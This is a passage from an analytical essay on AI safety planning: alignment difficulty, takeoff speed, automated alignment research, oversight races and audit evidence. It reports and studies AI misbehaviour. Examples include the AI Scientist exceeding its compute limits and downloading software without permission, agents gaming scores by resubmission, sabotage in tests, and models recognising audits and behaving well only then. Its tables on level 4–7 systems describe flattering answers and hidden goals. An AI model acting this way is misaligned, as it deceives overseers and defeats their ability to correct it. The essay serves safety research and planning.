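|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Probabilities for *D* become 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Probabilities for *D* become 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| The high value of *D* is 61 months | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
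| The middle value of *D* is 6 months | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

If the planner thinks a gain of at least 15 points justifies a year's delay, they should delay whether the probability of hard alignment is 0.2 or 0.4, so there is no point arguing over which is right. But increasing the hardest case from 60 months of work to 61 reverses the advice, although nobody could tell the two apart in advance. The part of the gain that depends on that month is an artefact of using a three-value distribution, and the planner should give it no weight. The middle value matters more, because researchers could try to find out whether ordinary alignment takes six months or twelve.

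A planner can thus use rough probabilities without treating them as precise. If every reasonable set of inputs supports the same action, the planner doesn't need to know which set is right. If different sets support different actions, the planner has to choose between them, get more evidence or use a decision rule that needs no prior.

### An infinite average wait

Uncertainty about takeoff speed can make the average useless even though every possible value is finite. Li and colleagues show this for the growth law in which AI does all the research. They let improvements arrive at random times, but the result is easiest to see without that randomness.

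Let ε be λ − β, the difference between the growth law's two exponents, which is positive when the returns to research, *r*, are above 1. If software quality grows at a rate *g* at the start, the growth law reaches infinity after:

*T*\* = 1 / (ε*g*)

With software doubling every 4.5 months, *g* is 0.154 per month. The central estimate of ε is 0.39, so the wait is 16.7 months. The earlier figure of 19 months is longer because it was based on a first doubling of exactly 4.5 months. Here, the 4.5 months sets only the initial growth rate, which rises during the first doubling. Halving ε doubles the wait, and as *r* approaches 1 from above, the wait grows without limit.

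Waiting longer than *t* months therefore requires ε to lie between 0 and 1/(*gt*). When *t* is large, this is a narrow band next to the critical value. If the planner's prior has a density π(0) there, the probability of being in the band is roughly its height times its width. Given that *r* is above 1, this becomes:

P(*T*\* > *t*) ≈ π(0) / (*gt* × P(ε > 0))

Everything on the right except *t* is constant, so the probability falls in proportion to 1/*t*. A wait of more than 40 years is half as likely as a wait of more than 20. If *r* were known and only the arrival of new ideas were random, the probability of a long wait would fall exponentially, which is much faster.

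The mean waiting time is infinite because the probability of a long wait declines so slowly. The mean is the total, over all times *t*, of the probability of waiting longer than *t*. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a prior for *r* that matches the interval of 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision. Under this prior, for long waits, the probability of waiting more than *t* months is about 8.67/*t*. The stretch from 10 to 20 years therefore adds about 6 months to the mean, as does the stretch from 20 to 40 years and every doubling after that.

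The prior gives a 74 percent probability that *r* is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, close to the 16.7 months from the best guess, with a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4 percent chance of waiting more than ten. The expected wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to come in this case. Li and colleagues stress that these figures illustrate the calculation and do not forecast AI development.

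The mean is infinite only because *r* could be extremely close to 1. If a planner could rule out values between 1 and 1.05, no wait would be longer than about eleven years and the mean would be finite. No existing data could justify ruling them out. But the growth law is least credible for very long waits, since *r* would have time to change.

*T*\* measures the time until the model's software quality becomes infinite, a milestone no planner needs. A 512-fold improvement (nine doublings) takes about 3.4 years if *r* is only just above 1, and less for any higher *r*. The average time to reach it is therefore finite, given that *r* is above 1, so the infinite mean of *T*\* is no reason to expect a takeoff that lasts for centuries.

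A plan based on averages can still fail when the distribution has a long tail. Suppose the longest takeoff in the invented example leaves 480 months instead of 48. The mean of *T* rises from 23 months to 153, but the chance of success without delay rises only from 0.58 to 0.67, because the extra time helps only where alignment takes 60 months. A planner who compared the means would expect the company to finish its safety work with more than ten years to spare.

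## How difficulty and speed depend on each other

The advice from the invented example depends heavily on the assumption that *D*, the months of safety work needed, and *T*, the months that takeoff leaves, are independent. If the planner keeps both distributions but believes that hard alignment always comes with fast takeoff, then *D* is 60 when *T* is 6, 12 when *T* is 18, and 3 when *T* is 48. The company succeeds in the last two cases, which have a total probability of 0.70. A 12-month delay would not raise that probability, because in the remaining case the company is 54 months short.

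If hard alignment comes with slow takeoff instead, *D* is 60 when *T* is 48 and 3 when *T* is 6. The chance of success is again 0.70, but the company now misses by only 12 months in the hard case, so the same delay makes success certain.

| How *D* and *T* go together | Success without delay | Success with 12-month delay | Gain | Delay that would make success certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard with fast | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 54 months |
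| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 54 months |
| Hard with slow | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 12 months |

The average time left over is −0.3 months in all three rows, and the pairing changes only how widely the margins spread around it. They range from −54 to 45 months if hard goes with fast, but only from −12 to 6 if hard goes with slow, because the company then gets the longest takeoff when alignment is hardest. The gain of 0.30 would disappear if the hardest case took 61 months instead of 60, so the last column is safer to rely on.

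Even a modest suspicion that hard alignment goes with fast takeoff can reverse a decision. If the planner gives that pairing probability *w* and otherwise treats difficulty and speed as independent, the gain from delay is 0.21 × (1 − *w*). A planner who wants a gain of at least 0.15 from a year's delay should refuse it once *w* is above 0.29. Being unsure which way the dependence runs is also different from assuming independence. If the two extreme pairings are equally likely, the gain is 0.15 rather than 0.21, because middle difficulty goes with middle speed in both.

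### Arguments for each pairing

One reason to expect hard alignment with fast takeoff is that intelligence may have a small, simple core that researchers could find largely from first principles. Progress would be sudden once somebody found it. Safety methods developed on earlier systems might not work on the new kind, and there would be few intermediate systems on which to test replacements. Language models have mostly improved through more computing power and many small changes, which is some evidence against this view. Automated researchers might still find such a core, though.

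One argument for expecting hard alignment to go with slow takeoff is that low returns to research labour would cause both. If takeoff is slow, a lot of research must be producing little extra capability, perhaps because neither small experiments nor theory can reliably predict what happens in large models. Alignment researchers use many of the same methods, so the same obstacles would hold them back. By the same reasoning, a fast takeoff would suggest that alignment also needs less labour.

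Opinions may follow the same pattern, since people who expect alignment to take a lot of labour also tend to expect a slow takeoff. This is an informal impression, and it is weak evidence about the world because both opinions could come from a general belief that research is hard. But it matters for pooling forecasts, because combining views on difficulty and speed separately loses the link between them, as in Bates's recombined survey answers.

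These arguments use "difficulty" differently. In the simple-core argument, it means needing new ideas that nobody can test in advance, while in the argument from returns, it means the amount of labour required. Both arguments could be right, so a planner who measures difficulty in person-years might expect hard alignment to come with slow takeoff, while one who measures it by how well people can verify a solution might expect hard alignment to come with fast takeoff.

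### Whether a slow takeoff makes alignment easier

Speed might also affect difficulty directly. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems would appear in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies would have commercial reasons to fix them. In a fast one, the danger might never become much more obvious than it is today, and the people who already worry about it would have to do most of the alignment work.

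Sceptics reply that companies fix only the faults they can see. When a social media feed promotes whatever gets the most clicks, users complain and the company changes the formula. A feed that shows people only opinions they share looks fine to them, so there is less pressure to change it. If developers train AI systems only until the complaints stop, they may leave the hidden faults in place. Some repairs are also too specific to help later. For example, patching a self-driving car a thousand times reveals little about how to align an AI that does research.

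The sceptics' example also partly supports the opposing view, since people did eventually notice echo chambers by seeing their effect on others. The disagreement depends mainly on how many of the dangerous faults people can find by using and testing weaker systems. If they can find nearly all of them, extra time with those systems considerably reduces the remaining work. But if even one fatal fault is invisible from the outside, more testing won't reveal it, though researchers could use the time to develop theory or interpretability tools that might.

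A planner has to separate this direct effect from correlation, because the same joint distribution can support opposite advice about a delay. In the example where hard alignment went with fast takeoff, the 12-month delay failed because *D* stayed at 60. Suppose instead that *D* is 60 because takeoff leaves only 6 months, and would fall to 12 if takeoff left 18. The same delay would then raise the chance of success from 0.70 to 1.

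The causal version is probably too optimistic about deliberate delay. A company that pauses for a year before training its next model has more time to study one generation of systems, whereas a naturally slow takeoff would let it study a series of gradually stronger ones. Spreading the delay over several generations would come closer to a slow takeoff.

### AI that speeds up both kinds of research

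Automating research would probably both shorten takeoff and speed up safety work. In the middle case of the example, safety work needs 12 months and takeoff leaves 18. If AI makes both safety and capability research four times as fast, the company needs 3 months and has 4.5, so it still succeeds. If safety research becomes only twice as fast while capability research becomes four times as fast, the company needs 6 months and fails. It finishes just in time if the speedup factor for safety research is two thirds of the factor for capability research. In this example, a fast takeoff is therefore no more dangerous than a slow one if safety work accelerates equally.

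In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can do one kind of safety research. They gave the agents small open models and ten faults to correct in them, including lying under pressure, flattering users and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The rules banned training on test questions and copying behaviour from a stronger model.

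Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Methods were excluded if they clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

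The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues found that the methods they selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

They also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

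In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging for plans in which each generation aligns the next, but the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index, and the result may not hold for a much larger jump in capability.

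Anthropic's research blog gives the study a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title fits the evidence better, because people had already identified all ten faults and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

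In the costly training case described earlier, this kind of automation might replace most of the human labour. It would help little with the fix that can't be verified, because the agents would have no score to improve. After an earlier experiment in which weak models supervised the training of stronger ones, Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations.

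*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives four reasons why automated safety research could hide more errors than human research does:

- Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that don't resemble human ones.
- Their solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate.
- Copies of a model share weights and training data, so their errors are more correlated than those of separate people.

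Extra labour is worth less when the workers make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw with probability 0.2, all three miss it with probability 0.008. If the reviewers are copies that always make the same mistake, the probability stays at 0.2 however many copies a company runs.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by luck. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The study is good evidence that AI can speed up safety work that has a trustworthy score. It gives much less reason to expect the same speed-up for work that people find hard to check, and that work may decide the outcome if alignment is hard.

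### The race between capability and oversight

Li and colleagues, in their October 2026 preprint, give a mathematical version of this race. They start from the growth law in which AI does all the research, with *A* as capability, and add a second quantity, *S*, for the quality of oversight, which covers alignment, control and monitoring. A fixed share θ of the AI labour works on oversight and the rest on capability. Oversight has its own versions of the exponents λ and β, written λ′ and β′:

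growth rate of capability ∝ (1 − θ)^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

growth rate of oversight ∝ θ^λ′ × *A*^λ′ / *S*^β′

Suppose oversight has kept level with capability so far, so *S* equals *A*. Oversight's growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ′−β′). If λ′ − β′ is smaller than λ − β, each improvement in capability raises oversight's growth rate less than capability's, and oversight eventually falls behind. The share θ is only a constant multiplier, so it can delay this but not prevent it.

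Li and colleagues prove the result for the case where λ is larger than β and capability heads towards infinity in finite time:

| Exponents | Ratio of oversight to capability, *S*/*A* |
|---|---|
| λ′ − β′ below λ − β | Falls towards zero |
| λ′ − β′ equal to λ − β | Settles at a level that depends on θ |
| λ′ − β′ above λ − β | Grows without limit |

If λ′ is below λ − β, oversight not only falls behind but stops at a finite level while capability continues to grow.

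A company could instead move a growing share of its AI labour out of capability research. At the central estimates of λ and β, moving 47 percent by the time capability has grown tenfold and 85 percent by the time it has grown a thousandfold would turn the explosion into steady exponential growth. But oversight can still fall behind capability. In an example by Li and colleagues with λ = 2, β = 1, λ′ = 1 and β′ = 2, if capability and oversight both start at 1, oversight has improved only about 208-fold by the time capability has grown 22,000-fold, even though more than 99 percent of the labour is then working on oversight.

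Safety budgets still matter, because the theorem describes what happens as capability approaches infinity, and planners care about a limited stretch of growth before that. Suppose λ and β take their central estimates for capability, λ′ is 1.2, and λ′ − β′ is 0.2 below λ − β. Raising oversight's share from 5 to 20 percent then makes oversight grow about 6.7 times as fast relative to capability, at any given levels of the two. The weaker exponents cancel that advantage only after capability has improved about 14,000-fold. By comparison, progress was ten times faster after a 360-fold improvement in the earlier calculation from the growth law. But if λ′ is 0.9 and the difference between λ − β and λ′ − β′ is 0.5, the advantage disappears after a 20-fold improvement.

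Giving oversight a larger share of the labour also delays the explosion. The time to the explosion is proportional to (1 − θ)^(−λ), so moving half of the labour from capability to oversight would make the wait about 2.6 times as long, or 44 months instead of 16.7. Budget shares can therefore determine whether a company solves a finite problem before a particular milestone, even if they don't change which quantity dominates in the limit.

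The model also assumes that more capable AI supplies proportionally more useful oversight labour. If the systems hide their faults or share blind spots, part of that labour is useless, and the effective λ′ may be lower than benchmark results suggest. A falling *S*/*A* ratio also doesn't necessarily mean failure. Li and colleagues assume that the ratio measures whether oversight is adequate, and some safety problems may need solving only once.

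Li and colleagues recommend measuring oversight's exponents as well as its budget. A company could begin by repeating the automated-research experiment with different numbers of agents and comparing how quickly they close the safety gap, which would give a rough estimate of λ′. β′ is harder to measure because it requires tracking how much more work each further improvement takes as the easy faults run out.

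## What noisy signals can reveal

How far a test result, an incident or a change in the pace of research should shift a planner's beliefs depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a planner thinks hard and easy alignment are equally likely, and an AI agent then escapes the computer system it was supposed to stay in. If such an incident is four times as likely when alignment is hard, the probability of hard alignment rises from 50 to 80 percent. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, because careless companies have incidents even when alignment is easy, the probability rises to 55 percent. Nobody has enough past cases to calculate this ratio, so planners have to estimate how likely such an incident would be in each case.

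### What to expect at each level of difficulty

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes what people might observe at different points on Martin's ten-level scale, which ranks difficulty by the technique that would be enough to align powerful AI.

| Levels | How systems fail | What ordinary tests would find |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | They pursue a slightly wrong goal without hiding it | Visible faults that ordinary fixes remove |
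| 4–5 | They behave well only when bad behaviour would soon be caught | Good behaviour, except where nobody can check the answer yet |
| 6 | They have a long-term goal of their own and wait for a chance to achieve it | Good behaviour, even in situations designed to tempt them |
| 7 | They also resist training that would change that goal | Apparently successful training |
| 8–10 | Methods that worked on weaker systems suddenly stop working | Steady progress until the failure |

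The AI Scientist, a system built to carry out research by itself, is a real case from the bottom of the scale. It tried to get around limits on its computing power and downloaded software libraries without permission. It did not try to hide this, and people noticed. Its developers had given it the goal of completing research, but that goal included no limits on resources.

The article's example for levels 4 and 5 is a hypothetical assistant that gives accurate answers whenever people can check them. A user asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, which no human expert can work out. The assistant gives the answer the user would prefer, because nobody can penalise it until the policy takes effect. A level 6 system, though more dangerous, would do better on a test of truthfulness. It would answer honestly because people would eventually discover a lie, and it would then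 lose the trust it needs.

When the article appeared in 2024, nobody had seen a failure above level 3 outside an experiment. In the closest case, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a given goal above everything else. The model reasoned that it should choose the answer that would get it through testing and into use. This showed that a model could reason this way, but the experimenters had pushed it to and had left out many of the ordinary safeguards.

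### When a system can recognise the test

If a misaligned model can tell when it is being tested, that can change what people should conclude from a clean result. In the invented example from earlier, a company needs 3, 12 or 60 months of safety work, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose it audits its model and finds no serious fault. In one version of the example, the model cannot tell that it is being tested. In the other, if the work needs 60 months, the model recognises the audit and usually behaves well during it.

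| | 3 months | 12 months | 60 months | Chance of success without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Probability of a clean result, unrecognised audit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| After a clean result | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Probability of a clean result, recognised audit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| After a clean result | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

A clean result from the recognised audit makes both the easiest and hardest cases more likely, because only models in the middle cases have faults they can't hide. The chance of success stays at 0.58. A planner who assumed that models could not recognise the audit would put the probability of the hardest case at 0.06 after a clean result, instead of 0.34. Finding a fault lowers that probability from 0.30 to 0.21.

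Repeating a recognisable audit helps little. Ten clean results in a row would still leave the hardest case with a probability of 0.23, even if the results were independent. With the unrecognised audit, two clean results would bring that probability below 0.01.

### Audits and incidents so far

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compiled recent audit results from several companies. OpenAI's monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out before answering, found deception in about 4.8 percent of cases for its o3 model and 1.6 percent for the later GPT-5.2. In Google DeepMind's simulated coding and research tasks, Gemini models committed sabotage in 2 to 3 percent of attempts. In Anthropic's audits, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour have halved about every four months across model generations.

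Known faults should become rarer if alignment is at levels 1 to 3, where developers find faults and remove them. But they would also become rarer in a harder world, because developers train against the faults they know about. Newer versions of Anthropic's audits tend to give the same models worse scores than earlier versions did. This suggests that the earlier audits missed part of the problem, though some of the difference may come from a change in the AI models that do the scoring.

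Models may also behave differently in tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger sees signs that they are getting better at recognising evaluations. DeepMind's result is slight evidence against the worst interpretation, that models behave well only in obvious tests. If that were true, the sabotage rate should have risen when DeepMind made its scenarios more realistic, but it fell to a fraction of a percent. However, the realistic scenarios may also have given the models less reason to misbehave. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because models cheat more often on difficult problems, and AI research probably contains more of those than everyday use does.

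Incidents also need careful interpretation. Like the AI Scientist, the swarm of OpenAI agents that Amodei cited exceeded its scope, which can happen at levels 1 to 3 if developers specify the goal badly. Such incidents would be stronger evidence that alignment is hard if agents exceeded their scope only when they expected nobody to notice, or if the behaviour persisted after repeated attempts to train it away. Known incidents are also a biased sample because they exclude any that nobody detected.

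A company might also shelve a model because it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. That would be some evidence that alignment is harder, because the company's usual training had failed to remove the fault. But its tests would have caught the fault before release, as we'd expect if alignment is fairly easy. How long the repair takes and whether the fault returns in the next model would be better evidence.

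### Two readings of current models

Hubinger thinks that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that developers have not yet faced the hard parts of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, so they have not had to oversee a system whose actions they cannot understand. The misaligned models found so far have also been easy to catch, because they write down their bad intentions in their reasoning and misbehave in made-up scenarios designed to provoke them.

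In early 2024, he listed three ways training could produce a misaligned model and estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem.

| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | Evidence by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a very large model to predict text | 5–10 percent | Models grew much larger without this happening |
| Further training that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15 percent | It has happened, in forms that are easy to detect |
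| Rewarding models for success in long tasks that affect the world | 20–25 percent | Companies have done little of this training |

He has since lowered the first estimate to between 1 and 5 percent, but he still considers the third cause the most worrying. The good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about it because hardly anyone has trained models heavily on tasks that reward gathering resources and influence, such as running a business for profit over several years. If models trained this way still behave well in ways that people can verify, that should be much stronger evidence than another year of good results from current training.

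Some researchers think existing evidence already suggests that alignment is tractable. They argue that language models behave more like the people whose writing they learned from, although older theories predicted that any very intelligent AI would pursue its goal ruthlessly. Each generation is only a little more capable than the last, so an aligned model can help supervise its successor. Tools that examine a model's internal activity have detected deception in models that researchers had trained to deceive. These researchers also expect to learn from failures, because no single new model is likely to gain enough power to take over.

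They are right that a theory should lose credibility when its predictions fail. But a theory about models trained on long tasks makes no clear prediction about models that have had little such training, so their behavior should count less against it. The two sides also disagree about whether failures would be recoverable. If developers used a misaligned model to design its successor, it could pass on its goals and leave taking over the world to the more capable system. Developers might not see the failure until several generations later.

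### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

EleutherAI built a mathematical model of whether people keep control as AI does more of the work of building AI. The model divides this work into cooperative labour, which helps to produce systems that people can oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which helps to produce systems that are harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself in the next generation. Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, but the model has no leakage in the other direction.

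Let *m* be the stock of methods for detecting misbehaviour and *e* the stock of ways in which misbehaviour escapes detection. The share of misbehaviour that people observe is:

observed share = *m* / (*m* + *e*)

People and cooperative AI add to *m*, while uncooperative AI adds to *e*. Automation itself also adds to *e*, because larger and faster systems are harder to inspect. People can fix only the faults they have observed, and fixing them takes time.

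In the central case, 5 percent of AI labour starts out uncooperative, and 6.2 percent of cooperative labour leaks into the uncooperative share. That share eventually settles at about 25 percent, which an example with 100 units of AI labour can explain. The 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, and leakage from the other 75 adds 4.65, for a total of 29.65. By this stage, people observe about a third of misbehaviour and have fixed slightly more than half of what they observe. Their fixes stop about 19 percent of the 29.65 uncooperative units, leaving 24. Some fixes discard output, which reduces total labour from 100 units to 96, so the uncooperative share is still 25 percent.

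EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10 percent as high risk, though it admits the line is somewhat arbitrary. Halving the leakage, roughly tripling the monitoring, or fixing faults about six times as fast would each keep the share below 10 percent. The most questionable assumption is that all the misbehaviour seen today reproduces itself in later systems. EleutherAI accepts that this is untrue now but expects it to become more accurate. If only a tenth does, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5 percent. The 25 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about where AI development is heading.

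The model is more useful for studying how much people could learn from observed misbehaviour. EleutherAI repeatedly sampled the model's uncertain inputs from wide ranges and counted a run as good if the uncooperative share ended below 10 percent. It then checked whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level of about 2.5 percent when AI labour matched human labour in building AI, and again when AI labour was five times as large.

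| Observation | Share of these worlds that end well |
|---|---|
| None | 35 percent |
| AI labour equals human labour, misbehaviour at or below today's level | 60 percent |
| AI labour equals human labour, misbehaviour above today's level | 29 percent |
| AI labour is five times human labour, misbehaviour at or below today's level | 79 percent |
| AI labour is five times human labour, misbehaviour above today's level | 22 percent |

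These figures imply that a low reading is roughly three times as likely in a good world as in a bad one at the first date, and roughly seven times as likely at the second. But the second reading comes about a year later if AI labour doubles every five months, as EleutherAI assumes in its central case. Among the sampled worlds where the uncooperative share ends above 20 percent, a quarter pass that level within five months of the first date.

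Even a long record of low readings cannot establish that a path is safe. For every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed misbehaviour always stayed within two percentage points of it. This can happen because people see only a product:

observed misbehaviour = actual misbehaviour × observed share

An observed misbehaviour rate of 4 percent could mean that 8 percent of AI labour is uncooperative and people detect half of its misbehaviour, or that 16 percent is uncooperative and they detect a quarter. The detection rate tends to fall as the uncooperative share grows, because a larger pool develops more ways to avoid detection. Counting rates within two percentage points of each other as a match is loose when today's rate is only 2.5 percent, so more precise audits might separate some of these pairs. Those audits would have to stay comparable from year to year, and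 existing ones give results that differ by more than two points.

Bad news is sometimes much clearer than good news. Many of the bad paths have no good counterpart, and an observed misbehaviour rate of 20 percent would prove that the true rate was above 10 percent. A sudden drop in cooperation from one model to the next should also be easier to detect than a gradual one, because the new model's misbehaviour appears in the audits before the model has had time to develop new ways of hiding it. If cooperation declines slowly, detection can decline too, and the observed rate may barely move.

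### Finding out what the tests miss

To interpret a low rate of misbehaviour, planners need an estimate of how much the tests miss. EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and auditing them again with newer methods. If an audit finds misbehaviour in 2 percent of a model's tasks, a better audit two years later finds 4 percent, and later, improved audits find no more, then the first audit probably caught about half. Companies would have to preserve the old models and a representative sample of the models' work, and the estimate would arrive years late. The rate could also level off because audits have stopped improving while still missing some misbehaviour.

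Researchers can get an earlier estimate by training a model to have a hidden fault and checking whether the tests find it. If nine out of ten tests miss the fault, a clean result is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. In experiments with agents hiding a secondary task, monitors caught between about 30 and 90 percent of cases, depending partly on whether they could read the agents' reasoning. But a fault that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises naturally.

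Hubinger also recommends looking inside models. A more capable model will be better at acting aligned in a test, but there is no clear reason it should be better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. Interpretability tools might therefore keep working after behavioural tests fail. That advantage would disappear at level 7 of Martin's scale, where systems change their own internal processes to avoid detection.

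### Evidence about takeoff speed

Most evidence about takeoff speed comes from measurements of AI capabilities or of the research that produces them. METR (2026), which assesses risks from frontier AI, examines whether AI capabilities will grow faster than they have over the past five years. One of its measures is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. A shorter doubling time for this horizon would be a sign of acceleration.

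A set of tasks cannot measure horizons much longer than its longest tasks. If those take a person two days, a model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of a week or a year. Writing and checking longer tasks takes time, so in a fast takeoff, horizons would probably grow past what the tests can measure just when people most needed the measurements.

Companies can also measure how much research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI and that this speeds up its work, though AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 working days for every human working day. Li and colleagues, who cite this figure, caution that it measures activity, not useful research, and that part of the increase came from extra computing power.

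If researchers delegated much more of their work to AI but progress didn't speed up by a similar amount, that would suggest that the tasks people still do are holding research back. Progress could still accelerate later if AI took over those tasks too.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a preprint from September 2026, compares the strength of this feedback with what a takeoff would require. By its rough estimates, AI progress would keep accelerating even if computing power and human labour stopped growing, provided that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since companies began using coding agents, the gain has been around 9 percent per point.

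This is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration today, but not strong evidence. The 9 percent figure depends on how much faster engineers think AI makes them, and developers tend to overestimate this. EleutherAI, for example, assumes a speed-up of 20 percent, although Anthropic's staff reported 50 percent. Correcting for overestimates would put the figure further below the threshold. But the figure has been rising and could cross the threshold later. In a METR note, two of the preprint's economists call the estimates very loose and say that an extended, rapid acceleration remains possible.

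Better data could narrow this uncertainty. The preprint recommends that companies publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It also distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as finding ways to make training more efficient, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, so a planner who measured only one kind could misjudge the other.

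### How soon people could detect an explosion

Even with perfect records, an observer would need time to distinguish an intelligence explosion from steady growth. Li and colleagues calculate how much time, using a version of the growth law in which improvements arrive one at a time, at random intervals. Each improvement multiplies software quality by 1 + *h*. In steady growth the average interval between improvements stays the same, but in an explosion each improvement makes later ones arrive faster by a factor of (1 + *h*)^ε, where ε is the difference between the law's two exponents. With improvements of 10 percent and ε at its central value of 0.39, each improvement makes later ones arrive about 3.8 percent faster.

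The observer records the intervals and decides between the two hypotheses after *n* improvements. At first the hypotheses predict almost the same intervals. After *k* improvements, the predictions differ by a proportion of roughly *k*ℓ, where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + *h*). The evidence from a single interval grows with the square of this difference, so the total evidence grows with the cube of *n*. The number of improvements needed is therefore a cube root:

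*n* ≈ (12*z*² / ℓ²)^(1/3)

The value of *z* depends on how often the observer may be wrong, and it is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. With ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1.1) = 0.0372, the formula gives about 29. The exact minimum here is 30, because the formula is exact only in the limit of very small improvements.

If software quality starts out doubling every 4.5 months, the first ten improvements take a total of 5.3 months on average in an explosion and 6.2 months with steady growth. Chance typically shifts either total by more than a month and a half, so the observer can't tell which is happening. By the thirtieth improvement, the average totals are 11.4 and 18.6 months, and the observer can tell. But the full explosion takes 17.0 months on average, so about two thirds of it has passed by then, and progress is three times as fast as at the start.

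The result depends heavily on the size of the improvements.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left | Range for nine cases in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

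If AI progress consists of many small steps, people could detect an intelligence explosion while most of it is still ahead, but if it comes from a few breakthroughs, they may have almost no time left by the time they notice. AI companies see many small improvements that outsiders never hear about, so they could have months more warning than a government that only watches model releases.

Li and colleagues made the test favourable to the observer, who knows the initial pace, how strong the acceleration would be, and that it would begin with the first improvement. If the initial pace is unknown, they expect the observer to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. With 10 percent improvements, that would leave only about three months. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of observations is enough for every case, because the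 acceleration could be too weak to notice. An observer who checks after every improvement also has more chances to raise a false alarm, so the 5 percent error rate would no longer hold.

A real observer would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Counting AI research results would raise the same problem, since some would turn out to be wrong and others would never improve a model. But an observer may have evidence that the test leaves out, such as direct measurements of how much AI contributes to research.

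Detecting an acceleration would not show that it will continue. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed long before that.

Even an observer who knew every parameter could not predict precisely when an explosion would end. If each improvement doubles software quality, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and in nine cases out of ten it is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that doubling time. This relative uncertainty does not shrink as the end approaches. A government that needed twelve months to respond, and wanted a 95 percent chance of being ready, would have to begin responding while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. The calculation by Li and colleagues starts with an expected doubling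 time of 4.5 months, which is already too short.

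## When to wait and learn before going further

For planners who can't tell whether alignment is hard, waiting for better evidence makes sense if the evidence might change their decision and if acting now would rule out a choice they may want later. Economists developed this argument in the 1970s for decisions about wild land.

### Option value

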